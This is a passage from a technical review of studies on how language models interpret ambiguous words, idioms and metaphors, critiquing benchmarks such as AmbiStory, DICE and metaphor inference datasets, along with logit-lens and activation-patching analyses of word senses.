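Some of the models' errors look like word association. In one story, a man who has rehearsed for years stands before a large audience. With the "table set, he waited for his cue", and at the end he is ready to play snooker. People gave the billiards-stick sense of "cue" an average rating of 2.8, because the rehearsals and the audience still suggested the sense of a signal to begin. DeepSeek-V3 rated the billiards-stick sense 5 and GPT-4o rated it 4. Gehring and Roth call words like "snooker" red herrings.

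Other errors are harder to explain. In one story, a girl on a backpacking trip "ended up in a strange state", liked it there and would go again. People rated the sense "administrative district of a nation" 4.4 on average, but three of the models rated it 2. The researchers suggest that the models distinguish a province from a country, as dictionaries do, while people ignore the difference. But an earlier sentence mentions challenges that left the girl "feeling different", so the models may instead have taken "state" to mean a state of mind, and the ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

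Most models did somewhat better when the story had an ending. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.3% on open stories to 77.5% on finished ones, and DeepSeek-V3's from 75.5% to 80.8%, but o3's hardly changed. The average gain was only about two points. People's ratings were not significantly closer together for finished stories than for open ones, though people chose 1 and 5 more often for finished stories. Gehring and Roth take this as a sign that models have more trouble than people when a story gives little information.

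However, neither measure isolates the effect of the ending. A sense's average rating differs by 1.18 points on average between the two endings, so a rating halfway between would typically be only 0.59 points from each and would count as right both times. A model could get much of its accuracy from the setup and from how common each sense is. A more informative test would check whether the model's rating moves in the same direction as people's when only the ending changes. The dataset would allow this comparison, but the study does not report it.

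Training the small models on the stories raised Llama's correlation with human ratings from 0.462 to 0.725 and Mistral's from 0.382 to 0.692, although none of the ambiguous words in the test had appeared in training. Part of the gain came from learning to use more of the rating scale, since before training, Llama answered 2 or 4 about 99% of the time. This can't explain the whole gain, because a model that gives only two answers can still reach a correlation of about 0.87 with evenly spread human ratings if it always gives the higher answer to the more plausible half.

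### SemEval-2026 Task 5

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. In Task 5 of the 2026 round, teams had to predict the average human ratings in the AmbiStory test set. Gehring (2026) told participants in *Evaluation Phase Starting Now* that the average of Spearman's ρ and accuracy would decide the ranking.

The winning team, SRCB, scored 0.93 for accuracy and 0.86 for correlation, an average of 0.89. Gehring and Roth's best model had averaged 0.79, and their best human raters 0.86. Islam and Erana's system came fourth, with 0.88 and 0.83. After the competition they added four more models, which raised its scores to 0.92 and 0.85, close to the winner's.

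Their method needed no training. They gave six commercial models from OpenAI and Google three prompts and averaged all the ratings. The first prompt asked for a rating of one sense. The second asked the model to work through five steps, such as examining the grammar and listing alternative senses, before giving a rating. The third presented both senses together and asked for a rating of each. The third prompt worked best for nearly every model on the development stories, a separate set for trying out systems. This result fits the scale, which defines plausibility by comparison with other senses.

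The step-by-step prompt did worst, averaging 0.69 across the ten models that Islam and Erana eventually tested, against 0.72 for the simple prompt and 0.74 for the comparison. They suggest that detailed analysis leads models away from people's intuitions. Reasoning before answering did give at least one model a small advantage on dictionary senses, which have an official answer.

Averaging the models' ratings improved accuracy much more than any prompt did. On the development stories, no single model exceeded 0.81, but the average of the first six reached 0.87. Even the three weakest models, none of which exceeded 0.72 alone, scored 0.812 when averaged. Averaging raised the scores without improving any model's interpretation of the stories, because individual errors partly cancelled out and the accuracy measure favours an average, since it often treats extreme ratings as wrong when people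 disagree.

The best systems' scores do not show that they understand the stories better than people do. The human score of 0.86 is for individuals, while Islam and Erana's extended system combined thirty ratings per item. An average of several people's ratings would probably also predict another group's average better than one person can. A fair comparison would use groups of models and people of the same size.

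Overall scores understate the trouble other teams' models had with ambiguous stories. In *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026) sorted the training items by how much people agreed about them. Their models came close to human ratings where people agreed, but struggled where they did not. Giving GPT-4o similar rated stories as examples raised its test accuracy only from 79.2% to 80.2%. The better of two trained models with about four billion parameters reached just 63.1%. Small models do not always fall so far behind GPT-4o, though. Jain, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained DeBERTa, a model that uses the words on both sides of a gap or target, and reached a correlation of 0.718, close to that of GPT-4o without further training in the original study.

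### From a rating to a next-word prediction

A good rating shows that a model can work out how plausible a sense is when asked. Gehring and Roth's prompt gives the story, then names the ambiguous word, offers one definition and asks for a number. That number is also a predicted token, so if the model answers immediately, the number's probability can depend on the sense. When a model simply continues a story, however, no question points out the ambiguous word or suggests what it might mean.

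The position of the clue also matters, because the endings come after the ambiguous word. A left-to-right model can combine "date" with the supermarket or the restaurant only once it reaches the ending. The rating question requires this, but a model could continue the restaurant story with the waiter bringing the menus without using any sense of "date".

A test of ordinary predictions could use the same stories. Take the continuation c, "They held hands all the way home", and replace "date" with "drive" as a neutral control. For each ending e, the effect of "date" is

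Δ(e, c) = log p(c | e, date) − log p(c | e, drive),

and the difference of differences is

D(c) = Δ(restaurant, c) − Δ(supermarket, c).

If the model tracks the sense of "date", the word should make a continuation about holding hands more likely after the restaurant than after the supermarket, beyond the effect of the places alone, and D(c) should be positive. The test would also need many stories, and continuations that favour the other sense, such as one about putting the fruit in a bowl.

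A model could do well on the ratings and still have a D near zero. Zhou and colleagues' smaller Mistral model had a similar weakness. It could identify senses one at a time but often failed to use them in a comparison. Conversely, untrained Llama may have been poor at turning a judgement into a number from 1 to 5 while its ordinary predictions already depended on the sense, so its low correlation is not good evidence that the stories had no effect on its predictions.

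## Idioms and metaphors: answers that follow the context and answers that follow trigger words

An idiom is a phrase with an established meaning that its separate words do not give, such as "kick the bucket" for "die". Many idioms can also be used literally. A model that has memorised the figurative meaning will be right whenever a writer intends it, so a test also needs sentences in which the writer means the words literally. Metaphors need a similar check, because a model may answer from the usual associations of a word in the metaphor, called a trigger word, instead of from the sentence.

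### The same phrase with two meanings

In older tests of idioms, a model could often get the right answer by treating any change in an idiom's usual wording as a sign of literal use. "He kicked the bucket" usually means that he died, but "The bucket was kicked by him" and "He kicked the tin bucket angrily" are about a real bucket. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, removed this clue with a dataset, DICE, that keeps each expression in the same form whether its use is literal or figurative. For example, one sentence advises against sanding "against the grain" because this can damage the wood. In another, a woman gives in out of duty, "but it still went against the grain".

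Every expression appears in as many literal sentences as figurative ones. A model that used only the expression would give the same answer for every sentence containing it, so it would get half of them right but never all of them.

GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and four annotators with university training in linguistics removed those in which the figurative meaning still came through. The figurative sentences came from existing collections. The final dataset has 2,066 sentences and covers 402 of the 783 expressions the researchers started with. They dropped some of the others, such as "set eyes on", because the annotators thought no context could override the usual meaning.

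Mi and colleagues asked 13 models whether the expression in each sentence was literal or figurative, wording the question three ways. The table shows the average results for seven of the models when they were given no solved example. The last three columns give the share of expressions for which a model got every sentence of that kind right.

| Model | Sentences right | All figurative | All literal | All of both |
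|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 81.8% | 72.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5% | 82.6% | 44.4% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.6% | 93.2% | 24.5% | 21.8% |
| Flan-T5 Large | 50.4% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Flan-T5 Small | 50.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The two Flan-T5 models behaved almost exactly like a model that uses only the expression. The larger one nearly always answered "figurative" and the smaller one "literal". Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 leaned strongly towards the figurative meaning, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o did about equally well on figurative and literal meanings.

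Even the best model got every sentence right for only 60% of the expressions. Much of the drop from 88% accuracy on single sentences is expected because the model has to get several sentences right for each expression, though Mi and colleagues take it as a sign that models rely on shallow clues. If a model has accuracy p on each sentence and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n sentences right with probability pⁿ. Expressions have about 5.1 sentences on average, so the expected rate is 0.885^5.1 ≈ 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.843^5.1 ≈ 0.42 for GPT-4o, and both models did slightly better than that.

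A better reason for doubt is that the scores depended on the wording of the question. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% had a standard deviation of almost 10 points across the three versions, and adding a single solved example raised it to 63.5%. Some of GPT-4o's errors may have come from misinterpreting the instructions rather than the idioms.

Some surface clues remain even when the wording is identical. "Carpenters", "sand" and "wood" suggest the literal sense of "grain", so a model could label that sentence by its topic. The literal sentences are also much shorter, at 15 words on average against 28, but a model not trained on the dataset would have had little chance to learn that difference.

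To see whether familiarity could explain the scores, Mi and colleagues counted how often the expressions appeared in a web corpus of 52 billion words. For 9 of the 13 models, they found no consistent relation between frequency and accuracy. With more frequent expressions, models tended to do better on literal uses and worse on figurative ones, and these trends seem to cancel out. The researchers suggest that models may have seen frequent expressions in both uses and default to the literal one, but they did not test this.

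They also measured the log probability that each model assigned to each sentence, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, or its total surprisal with the sign reversed. The Llama models were more accurate on sentences to which they assigned higher probability, while for the Flan-T5 models the relation was negative or close to zero. A more probable sentence may also be clearer, so the pattern in the Llama models does not show that they ignored the context.

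### Newer models and the pull of the usual meaning

Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped create the DICE dataset, tested newer open models on it in *Stands to Reason*. They report F1, which is usually close to accuracy on a balanced dataset like this one. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.873, and a version trained to reason before answering scored 0.866. The same kind of training raised Qwen2.5 14B from 0.800 to 0.863 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.816 to 0.857.

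These scores look no better than the best ones of 2024, but some of the answers counted as errors are acceptable. Three of the researchers examined 15 supposed mistakes on DICE from each reasoning model. For each of the three largest models, they accepted 6 or 7 of the 15 answers because the label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. If that share held for all the 32B model's mistakes, its error rate would be about 7% instead of 13%, but 15 items are too few to make this estimate reliable. The result also doesn't mean that much of DICE is mislabelled, since an accurate model's few disagreements with the labels will include many of the bad items.

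The larger models could usually define an idiom even when they misclassified its use. The two smallest often could not, but giving them a definition did not improve their scores on DICE. Having an idiom's definition is evidently not enough to tell whether a sentence uses it in that sense.

Outside English, even much stronger models have had difficulty with literal uses of idioms. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected idioms in 18 languages and dialects and put them into sentences and dialogues. The models chose among four meanings: the correct figurative one, the correct literal one, an incorrect figurative one and an incorrect literal one. Random guessing would score 25%.

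| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 97.0% | 35.2% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Emirati Arabic, Indonesian, Vietnamese | 97.2% | 76.8% | 99.2% | 72.1% |
| 12 languages and dialects with less digital text | 86.7% | 58.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% |

Some answer options were flawed. The researchers prepared the literal options to fit the dialogues, so these options may not match the separate sentences, especially in Japanese. This cannot be the main cause of the low scores, because GPT-5.2's overall accuracy in the first group of languages was only two points higher on dialogues (67.1%) than on sentences (65.1%). Native speakers could also do the task, averaging 94% on a sample from nine of the languages, while the best commercial model for each language averaged 81%. In Russian, the figures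 were 99% and 65%. The comparison did not include Chinese, which supplies nearly half the idioms in the first group.

The models' preferences without context help explain the result. When Almheiri and colleagues asked models to choose between the figurative and literal meanings of an isolated idiom, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the figurative one by 79 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 55. Mixtral, an older and weaker model, had almost no preference. It had the highest accuracy of all the models on literal uses, at 64%, along with lower scores on figurative uses.

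This failure is therefore not limited to old models or bad test items. The models had trouble setting aside a familiar meaning but did best on the figurative uses, so the failure has little to do with difficulty understanding figurative language. DICE may hide the same tendency because its question mentions both kinds of use, which can prompt a model to check which one applies. A question about what a phrase means is more likely to bring out the usual answer. The tests also differ in language, so checking this explanation would require asking the same model both questions in one language.

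*ID10M-JAM* (Golan Hashiloni, Livyatan and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the topic of the passage conflicts with the meaning of the idiom. Literal clues come before figurative uses, and figurative clues come before literal ones. People confirmed that the passages were natural and that the meaning was still clear. A model that labelled the carpenters' "grain" by topic would fail on these passages, and the paper reports systematic weaknesses in how models used the context.

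A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right meaning somewhere in its network. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-war between idioms’ figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, found that both readings of an idiom remain available inside left-to-right transformers.

### Word overlap in tests of metaphor

Many tests of metaphor use inference. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. For example, the hypothesis "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant" should follow from the premise "Her mind is a steel trap".

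People who write such tests often produce the hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested whether the resulting word overlap explains the high scores. They used five English datasets, but only Meta4XNLI consists of sentences that were not written to test metaphor. They ran seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models either named the relation between the sentences or answered a yes-or-no question about it. The prompt that worked best combined the yes-or-no question with solved examples and instructions to reason step by step.

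The researchers then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The literal versions were harder for the best model, Qwen2.5 72B, in all five datasets, though they should have been easier if metaphor were the main difficulty. The table also gives the Levenshtein distance between premise and hypothesis, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, so a small distance means a large overlap.

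| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, literal | Distance, original | Distance, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12.4 | 35.2 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101.4 | 108.4 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27.3 | 36.3 |

The literal versions had less overlap and were slightly longer. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect the scores more than metaphor does.

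In one example from IMPLI, the premise is "And they felt it rising, rising" and the hypothesis is "And they felt the carpet rising, rising". The hypothesis does not follow, because "it" could be anything, and Qwen answered correctly. Turning one sentence into the other takes nine character changes, ignoring the final punctuation. The rewritten premise was "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height". It is 25 characters longer than the hypothesis, so turning one into the other takes at least 25 changes. With this premise, Qwen wrongly answered that the hypothesis followed.

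Overlap does seem to have helped here, more likely because two nearly identical sentences leave only one difference to judge than because the overlap itself gave away the answer. A model that took similar sentences as a sign of "yes" would have been wrong on the original item and more likely to be right on the rewritten one. IMPLI deliberately kept the overlap high in false hypotheses, so this shortcut would fail on all of them, but Qwen scored 95%.

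The steel-trap item is harder to explain by overlap, because its two sentences share no words. Qwen still got it right. It was marked wrong after the rewriting, when the premise became "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory". Someone can have an excellent memory and still forget trifles, so "no" is a reasonable answer. In another item, the rewriting changed Chanel's "muse" to a woman who worked as a model for the company. Qwen correctly did not infer that she was a muse, but this counted as an error. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri list such changes of meaning among the causes of the lower scores, but they do not count the errors from each cause.

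The comparison between datasets is also weaker than it looks. Meta4XNLI has by far the longest sentences and the largest distances, yet Qwen scored higher on it than on FLUTE and Fig-QA. Longer sentences tend to have larger distances even when they share the same proportion of their words, so the measure does not separate overlap from length.

Metaphor did affect the smaller models. On Fig-QA, all four models with up to 8 billion parameters did better on the literal versions, by between 1.5 and 7.3 points, even though those versions had lower overlap. All three larger models did better on the metaphors. Fig-QA's inventive comparisons, such as calling a computer a tortoise, may have been too hard for the small models. A cleaner experiment would use four versions of every item, metaphorical and literal, each with high and low overlap, with people checking the answers to all four.

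### Trigger words, and three measures of their influence

An arms race is a contest in which countries build up weapons. Only "race" is metaphorical, since "arms" is meant literally. Wachowiak and Gromann (2023) asked GPT-3 which area of experience such metaphors draw on, and it answered "war" for "arms race". "Arms" and "war" often occur together, and the model apparently relied on that association instead of working out what the contest is compared to.

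That example comes from an old model. In *Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for related weaknesses in seven later models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They avoided multiple-choice questions after all seven models had answered only about half of them correctly on Fig-QA metaphors. The format matters, since Qwen2.5 72B correctly answered 85% of Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's yes-or-no questions about metaphors from the same dataset.

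Instead, Ye and colleagues had the models explain the metaphors in their own words. An embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, converted each explanation M into a vector. The researchers compared it with a plane through the vectors of three literal sentences on the same concept, two by people and one by the model. If P(M) is the nearest point on the plane, the distance is

d = ‖M − P(M)‖.

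A large distance is supposed to mean that the explanation has strayed from the concept. For example, saying that monks have "the honor of a lawyer" presumably means that they are not very honourable, but one explanation was that they had "the privilege of legal representation". That explanation had a distance of 0.79, compared with 0.12 for one that described "the honor of a knight" as prestigious recognition. Average distances ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

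Ye and colleagues conclude from this distance and a related measure of angle that 15% to 25% of the output is irrelevant to the intended concept. The figure comes from the geometry and not from people judging the answers, so it isn't the share of interpretations that are wrong. The distance also can't detect a reversed meaning, because "I can eat a lot" and "I eat little" help to define the same plane. The explanation "I have a very large appetite", for someone with the appetite of an elephant, had a distance of 0.14 from that plane. "I have a very small appetite", for the appetite of a chipmunk, had a distance of 0.16, so a model could swap the two explanations and get both wrong with almost no change in its score.

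To measure how much models use context, Ye and colleagues asked them for twenty literal substitutes for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. They also did the reverse, asking for metaphorical substitutes for literal words. The average overlap score between the two lists ranged from 65% to 82%, depending on the model and the direction. They take this as evidence that models rely on stored links between words and make little use of the sentence. However, they gave two lists the maximum score if the lists had even one word in common, so a model could change nineteen of its twenty suggestions after seeing the sentence and still appear to have ignored it.

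The third experiment tested whether models could detect metaphors in altered sentences. Accuracy on the original sentences was low, between 18% and 53%. Most models did better when an ungrammatical word replaced the metaphorical one. For example, "The council appealed by case stated" became "The council complainant by case stated". DeepSeek-R1 rose from 29% to 46% and GPT-4 from 35% to 44%. Ye and colleagues infer that models treat odd wording as a sign of metaphor. This is plausible, but all the test sentences contain a metaphorical word, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would call an odd literal sentence a metaphor.

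Putting the words in random order had the opposite effect on most models. GPT-4o fell from 29% to 8%, and Qwen-Turbo from 30% to 1%. Scrambling a sentence should make no difference to a model that responds only to "appealed", so these models must have used more than the trigger word. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable fall.

### Metaphors that are new to the model

"Arms race" is a conventional metaphor, so novel metaphors are a stricter test. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024) asked GPT-4 to interpret metaphors from Serbian poems in English translation, which were unlikely to be in its training data. Judges who did not know that a model was involved rated GPT-4's interpretations above those of college students. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat stored links between words, although GPT-4's fluent style may have raised its ratings.

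Boisson, Ushio and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Metaphors Processed by Language Models?*, examined probabilities as well as answers. They compared sentences by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For a sentence of m tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) · Σ_j log p(x_j | earlier tokens) ).

One dataset has 120 sets of three sentences, each with a literal sentence ("These marks are bruises"), a metaphor ("Failures are bruises") and a nonsensical sentence ("Bottles are bruises"). The opening nouns have similar frequencies, which matters because word frequency also affects surprisal. Nearly all the models gave the metaphors lower probabilities than the literal sentences. However, most of the left-to-right models gave the metaphors perplexities closer to those of the literal sentences than to those of the nonsensical ones.

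The result was less favourable for comparisons between pairs of words, such as the metaphor "Answer is to riddle what key is to lock" and the nonsensical "Answer is to riddle what jersey is to number". The metaphors' perplexities were closer to those of the nonsensical comparisons, although the gap widened in the largest left-to-right models. When Boisson and colleagues asked models to identify the comparisons that made sense, the larger models were at least as accurate on metaphors as on other analogies.

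A model can tell a metaphor from nonsense without working out what the metaphor means. Failures and bruises both involve harm, and bottles do not, so an association between two nouns could produce the same order of probabilities. Boisson and colleagues' strongest model was GPT-4, and the two metaphor studies of 2025 also used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models handle a new metaphor, but the flaws in the tests would affect those models too.

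## What models predict after an ambiguous word

Scott and colleagues studied word senses through ordinary prediction, whereas other tests often ask the model a question about the word. They put the same word into contexts that call for different senses, and compared the hidden states and next-word predictions of three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers).

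The researchers used homonyms, such as "bank", and polysemes that gained a sense through technology or slang, such as "mouse", "cloud" and "sick". In one "mouse" sentence, a cat chases a mouse across the kitchen floor. The other is "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. Depending on the model, 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs passed the checks for the main experiment.

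### A provisional prediction from every layer

A transformer normally computes its prediction from the hidden state after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the hidden states of earlier layers. If h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into one score per token, then the provisional scores are

z_l = W · h_l,

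and the usual formula converts them into probabilities. This often gives sensible results because each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it, so a state from the middle of the network may already be in a form that the last step can use.

Scott and colleagues took three measures at the ambiguous word in every layer. The first is the cosine distance between the hidden states in the two contexts,

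d = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖),

which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. They also calculated the cosine distance between the two sets of provisional scores, and the KL divergence between the two provisional predictions.

These are the averages for GPT-2, whose layers they grouped as early (0–3), middle (4–8) and late (9–11):

| | Early | Middle | Late |
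|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms, distance between hidden states | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Homonyms, KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Polysemes, distance between hidden states | 0.064 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
| Polysemes, KL divergence | 1.40 | 8.60 | 16.00 |

The hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. The other two models showed the same pattern. For homonyms, the median distance rose from 0.48 to 0.55 and fell back to 0.48 in Llama, and rose from 0.38 to 0.63 and fell to 0.42 in Qwen. The KL divergence was highest in the late layers of both. Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction between senses survives in the late layers in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. This would matter for search engines and other programs that use cosine distance to compare the meanings of texts.

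The return is only partial in GPT-2, where the late hidden states are still more than twice as far apart as the early ones. The distance between GPT-2's provisional scores did not fall, and for polysemes it rose from 0.101 to 0.290 to 0.410. In this model, then, even a cosine measure shows the growing difference once the hidden states are multiplied by W.

Homonyms and polysemes gave similar results, but the polysemes had senses that were far apart, such as "mouse" for a rodent and for a computer device. The similarity is therefore weak evidence about closely related senses, such as those of "cold" in "cold soup" and "a cold morning".

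### Why the two measures can move apart

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of two vectors, but probabilities also depend on the size of the scores. In this example, the model chooses between two words, and the second row shows the same scores multiplied by ten.

| Scores in context A | Scores in context B | Cosine distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
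| 20, 10 | 10, 20 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

The larger scores make both predictions almost certain, so the KL divergence rises from 0.46 to 10 nats although the directions have not changed. A model's predictions can therefore diverge across the layers because they become more confident, even if the senses separate no further.

Overconfident predictions may explain part of the increase in KL divergence in GPT-2. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 16.45 means that the words that are likely in one context are typically about 14 million times less probable in the other. That is implausible for real predictions after a word like "bank", since a comma or "and" could follow it in either sense. GPT-2 normally rescales the hidden state before computing scores, but the study's description of the lens doesn't mention this step. Without it, the provisional predictions would become far too confident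 in late layers, where hidden-state vectors tend to be longer. Some of Llama's late predictions were so close to certain that the divergence was infinite, and the researchers had to analyse ranks instead. The KL divergences are therefore more reliable for ranking the layers than for measuring how much the predictions differ.

The lens has other problems. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. Their tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer. Scott and colleagues kept the original version, partly because the correction's training favours the final output over what a middle layer contains.

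### Clues that come too late

In some of the sentence pairs, the clue to the ambiguous word's meaning comes too late to affect the prediction at that word. The pair about a pen for writing and a pen for pigs has this flaw, as does the pair "The crane waded through the shallow water" and "The crane lifted the steel beam."

According to the sentence lists, however, the "crane" pair was used for GPT-2 and Llama, and the "pen" pair for all three models. A pair was included only if the KL divergence between its predictions was above 0.5, but at "pen" the divergence is exactly zero. The check must therefore have used a later position for such pairs, perhaps the end of the sentence. A model will make different predictions after "pigs" than after "writing", regardless of how it processed "pen".

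Activation patching needs an ambiguous word in the same position in both sentences, so the researchers wrote a separate set of sentences for it. They illustrate the method with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", but patching at "bank" could not change anything there because the sentences are identical up to that word. Their list has a better pair, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". Most pairs on the list have different words before the target, but these do not always settle the sense. One pair used with Llama and Qwen contrasts a "blue pen" with a "large pen", and a large pen could still be for writing.

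### Copying a hidden state from one context to the other

In the patching experiment, Scott and colleagues copied the hidden state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens were also among the ten most likely in the source sentence. The table shows the results for homonyms when they copied from the first sentence to the second. The figures were similar for polysemes and for copying in the other direction.

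| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Copying an early hidden state may have had almost no effect. The researchers kept only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before patching, so an overlap of 0.34 could be close to the starting point.

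The researchers present the late-layer figures as causal evidence that hidden states still carry the distinction after moving closer together. The hidden states do carry it, but the experiment could hardly have shown anything else. Changing the hidden state at "bank" in a late layer leaves few or no layers through which to affect later words, so the near-complete overlap implies that the researchers read the prediction at "bank" itself. After the last layer, that prediction depends only on the hidden state there, so copying the state must reproduce the source prediction exactly, whether the copy is between two senses of "bank" or between unrelated words such as "soup" and "reply".

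The middle layers are more informative. In GPT-2, copying the hidden state from layers 4 to 8 reproduced nearly 80% of the source sentence's top predictions, although several layers could still draw on the words of the other sentence. By that depth, the hidden state at the ambiguous word contains most of what separates the two predictions. This may include the topic and grammar of the sentence as well as the word's sense.

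### What happens when one layer is switched off

The ablation experiment set the hidden states at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the contexts' hidden states disappeared from later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing a layer in the first half removed nearly all of the difference, and zeroing a late one removed about 10%. Qwen was similar, with a sharp change around layer 30 of 64.

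Llama behaved differently. Its hidden states lost only 4% to 14% of their separation, but its provisional predictions lost 95% to 100% of theirs, whichever layer the researchers switched off. They could not explain this. Llama and Qwen share several design features that GPT-2 lacks, yet Qwen's results resembled GPT-2's. The researchers did not test whether the differences between models were statistically significant.

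Setting a layer's hidden state to zero deletes the contributions of all earlier layers as well as that layer's own. A large loss therefore doesn't show that this layer separates the senses. Removing only what the layer adds would be a more specific test.

### Topic, grammar and the selection of pairs

Scott and colleagues could not measure how often models make different predictions for different senses of a word, because they selected homonym pairs for which the predictions differed enough. For the patching experiment, the KL divergence between the two predictions had to exceed 1.0. Of about 110 pairs prepared, 66 passed for GPT-2, 74 for Llama and 86 for Qwen.

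The pair "The small mouse runs very quickly" and "The wireless mouse works very smoothly" was rejected for every model, as were the pairs contrasting a brown bat with a wooden bat and a heavy rock with a loud rock. In each of these pairs, the word is a noun in both sentences and one adjective indicates its sense. The reasons for individual rejections are not recorded, but the predictions probably did not differ enough. A mismatch in position is unlikely because the target is the third word in all of these sentences.

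By contrast, the word changes its part of speech in about 70% of the pairs that GPT-2 passed. "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards" are a typical pair. A model can predict "the" after "arm" in the second sentence by registering that "arm" is a verb that needs an object, without distinguishing a limb from supplying weapons.

The control for word order did not test the effect of part of speech, because "cat" and "mouse" remain nouns when they trade places. In Llama, the hidden states for homonyms were much further apart than those for reordered words (0.483 versus 0.113 in early layers, 0.546 versus 0.223 in middle layers and 0.482 versus 0.190 in late layers). Word order alone therefore cannot explain the separation, but topic and part of speech still could. The control also did not measure predictions.

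A better control would put a word with one relevant sense into the same contexts. For "steep bank" and "local bank", it could be "road". The difference of differences for the continuation "manager" would be

D(manager) = ( log p(manager | local, bank) − log p(manager | local, road) )
− ( log p(manager | steep, bank) − log p(manager | steep, road) ).

A positive value would show that "bank" raises the probability of "manager" more in "local bank" than in "steep bank". A change in part of speech could not produce this effect, because "bank" is a noun in both phrases.

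### Do people and models use part of speech?

In *Context and POS in Action*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied part of speech using 64 Chinese homonyms. Half had two noun senses or two verb senses, and half had one noun sense and one verb sense. Chinese is useful here because its words carry few grammatical endings. The researchers wrote eight sentence pairs for each homonym, varying whether the senses matched and whether the sentences were alike. For example, *fensi* can mean "fans" or "vermicelli". One pair, which differs only in the adjective in Chinese, translates as "The excited fans surprised the experts" and "The expired vermicelli surprised the experts".

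People and models rated how similar the word's meaning was in the two sentences, from 1 to 7, and the analysis reduced each rating to "same" or "different". The 55 people included were right 86.9% of the time, but anyone who scored below 70% had been excluded. The best model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 68.9%, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. Several models gave all 512 pairs the same rating, so their low scores partly reflect trouble using the scale.

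Similar sentences helped both people and the 8B Qwen model when the senses matched, and hindered them when the senses differed. Relying on the surrounding words would produce this kind of error. In the easier conditions, people responded faster and the model assigned lower surprisal to the correct ratings.

Part of speech affected people's reaction times only when the sentences were alike and the senses differed. Xie and colleagues found no such effect in the model and conclude that only people use part of speech. They suggest this difference may explain the models' lower accuracy.

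The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study describes people as slower when the two senses belonged to different parts of speech, but its table of comparisons shows the opposite sign, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. The analysis of people used more than 22,000 responses, compared with about 350 for the model, which makes a small effect much easier to detect in people. The model did show a significant interaction between part of speech and context for pairs with matching senses (p = 0.013). Nobody directly tested whether people and the model differed. A model could also use part of speech when it predicts the next word but not when it gives a rating.

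### When a model's ratings do not match its hidden states

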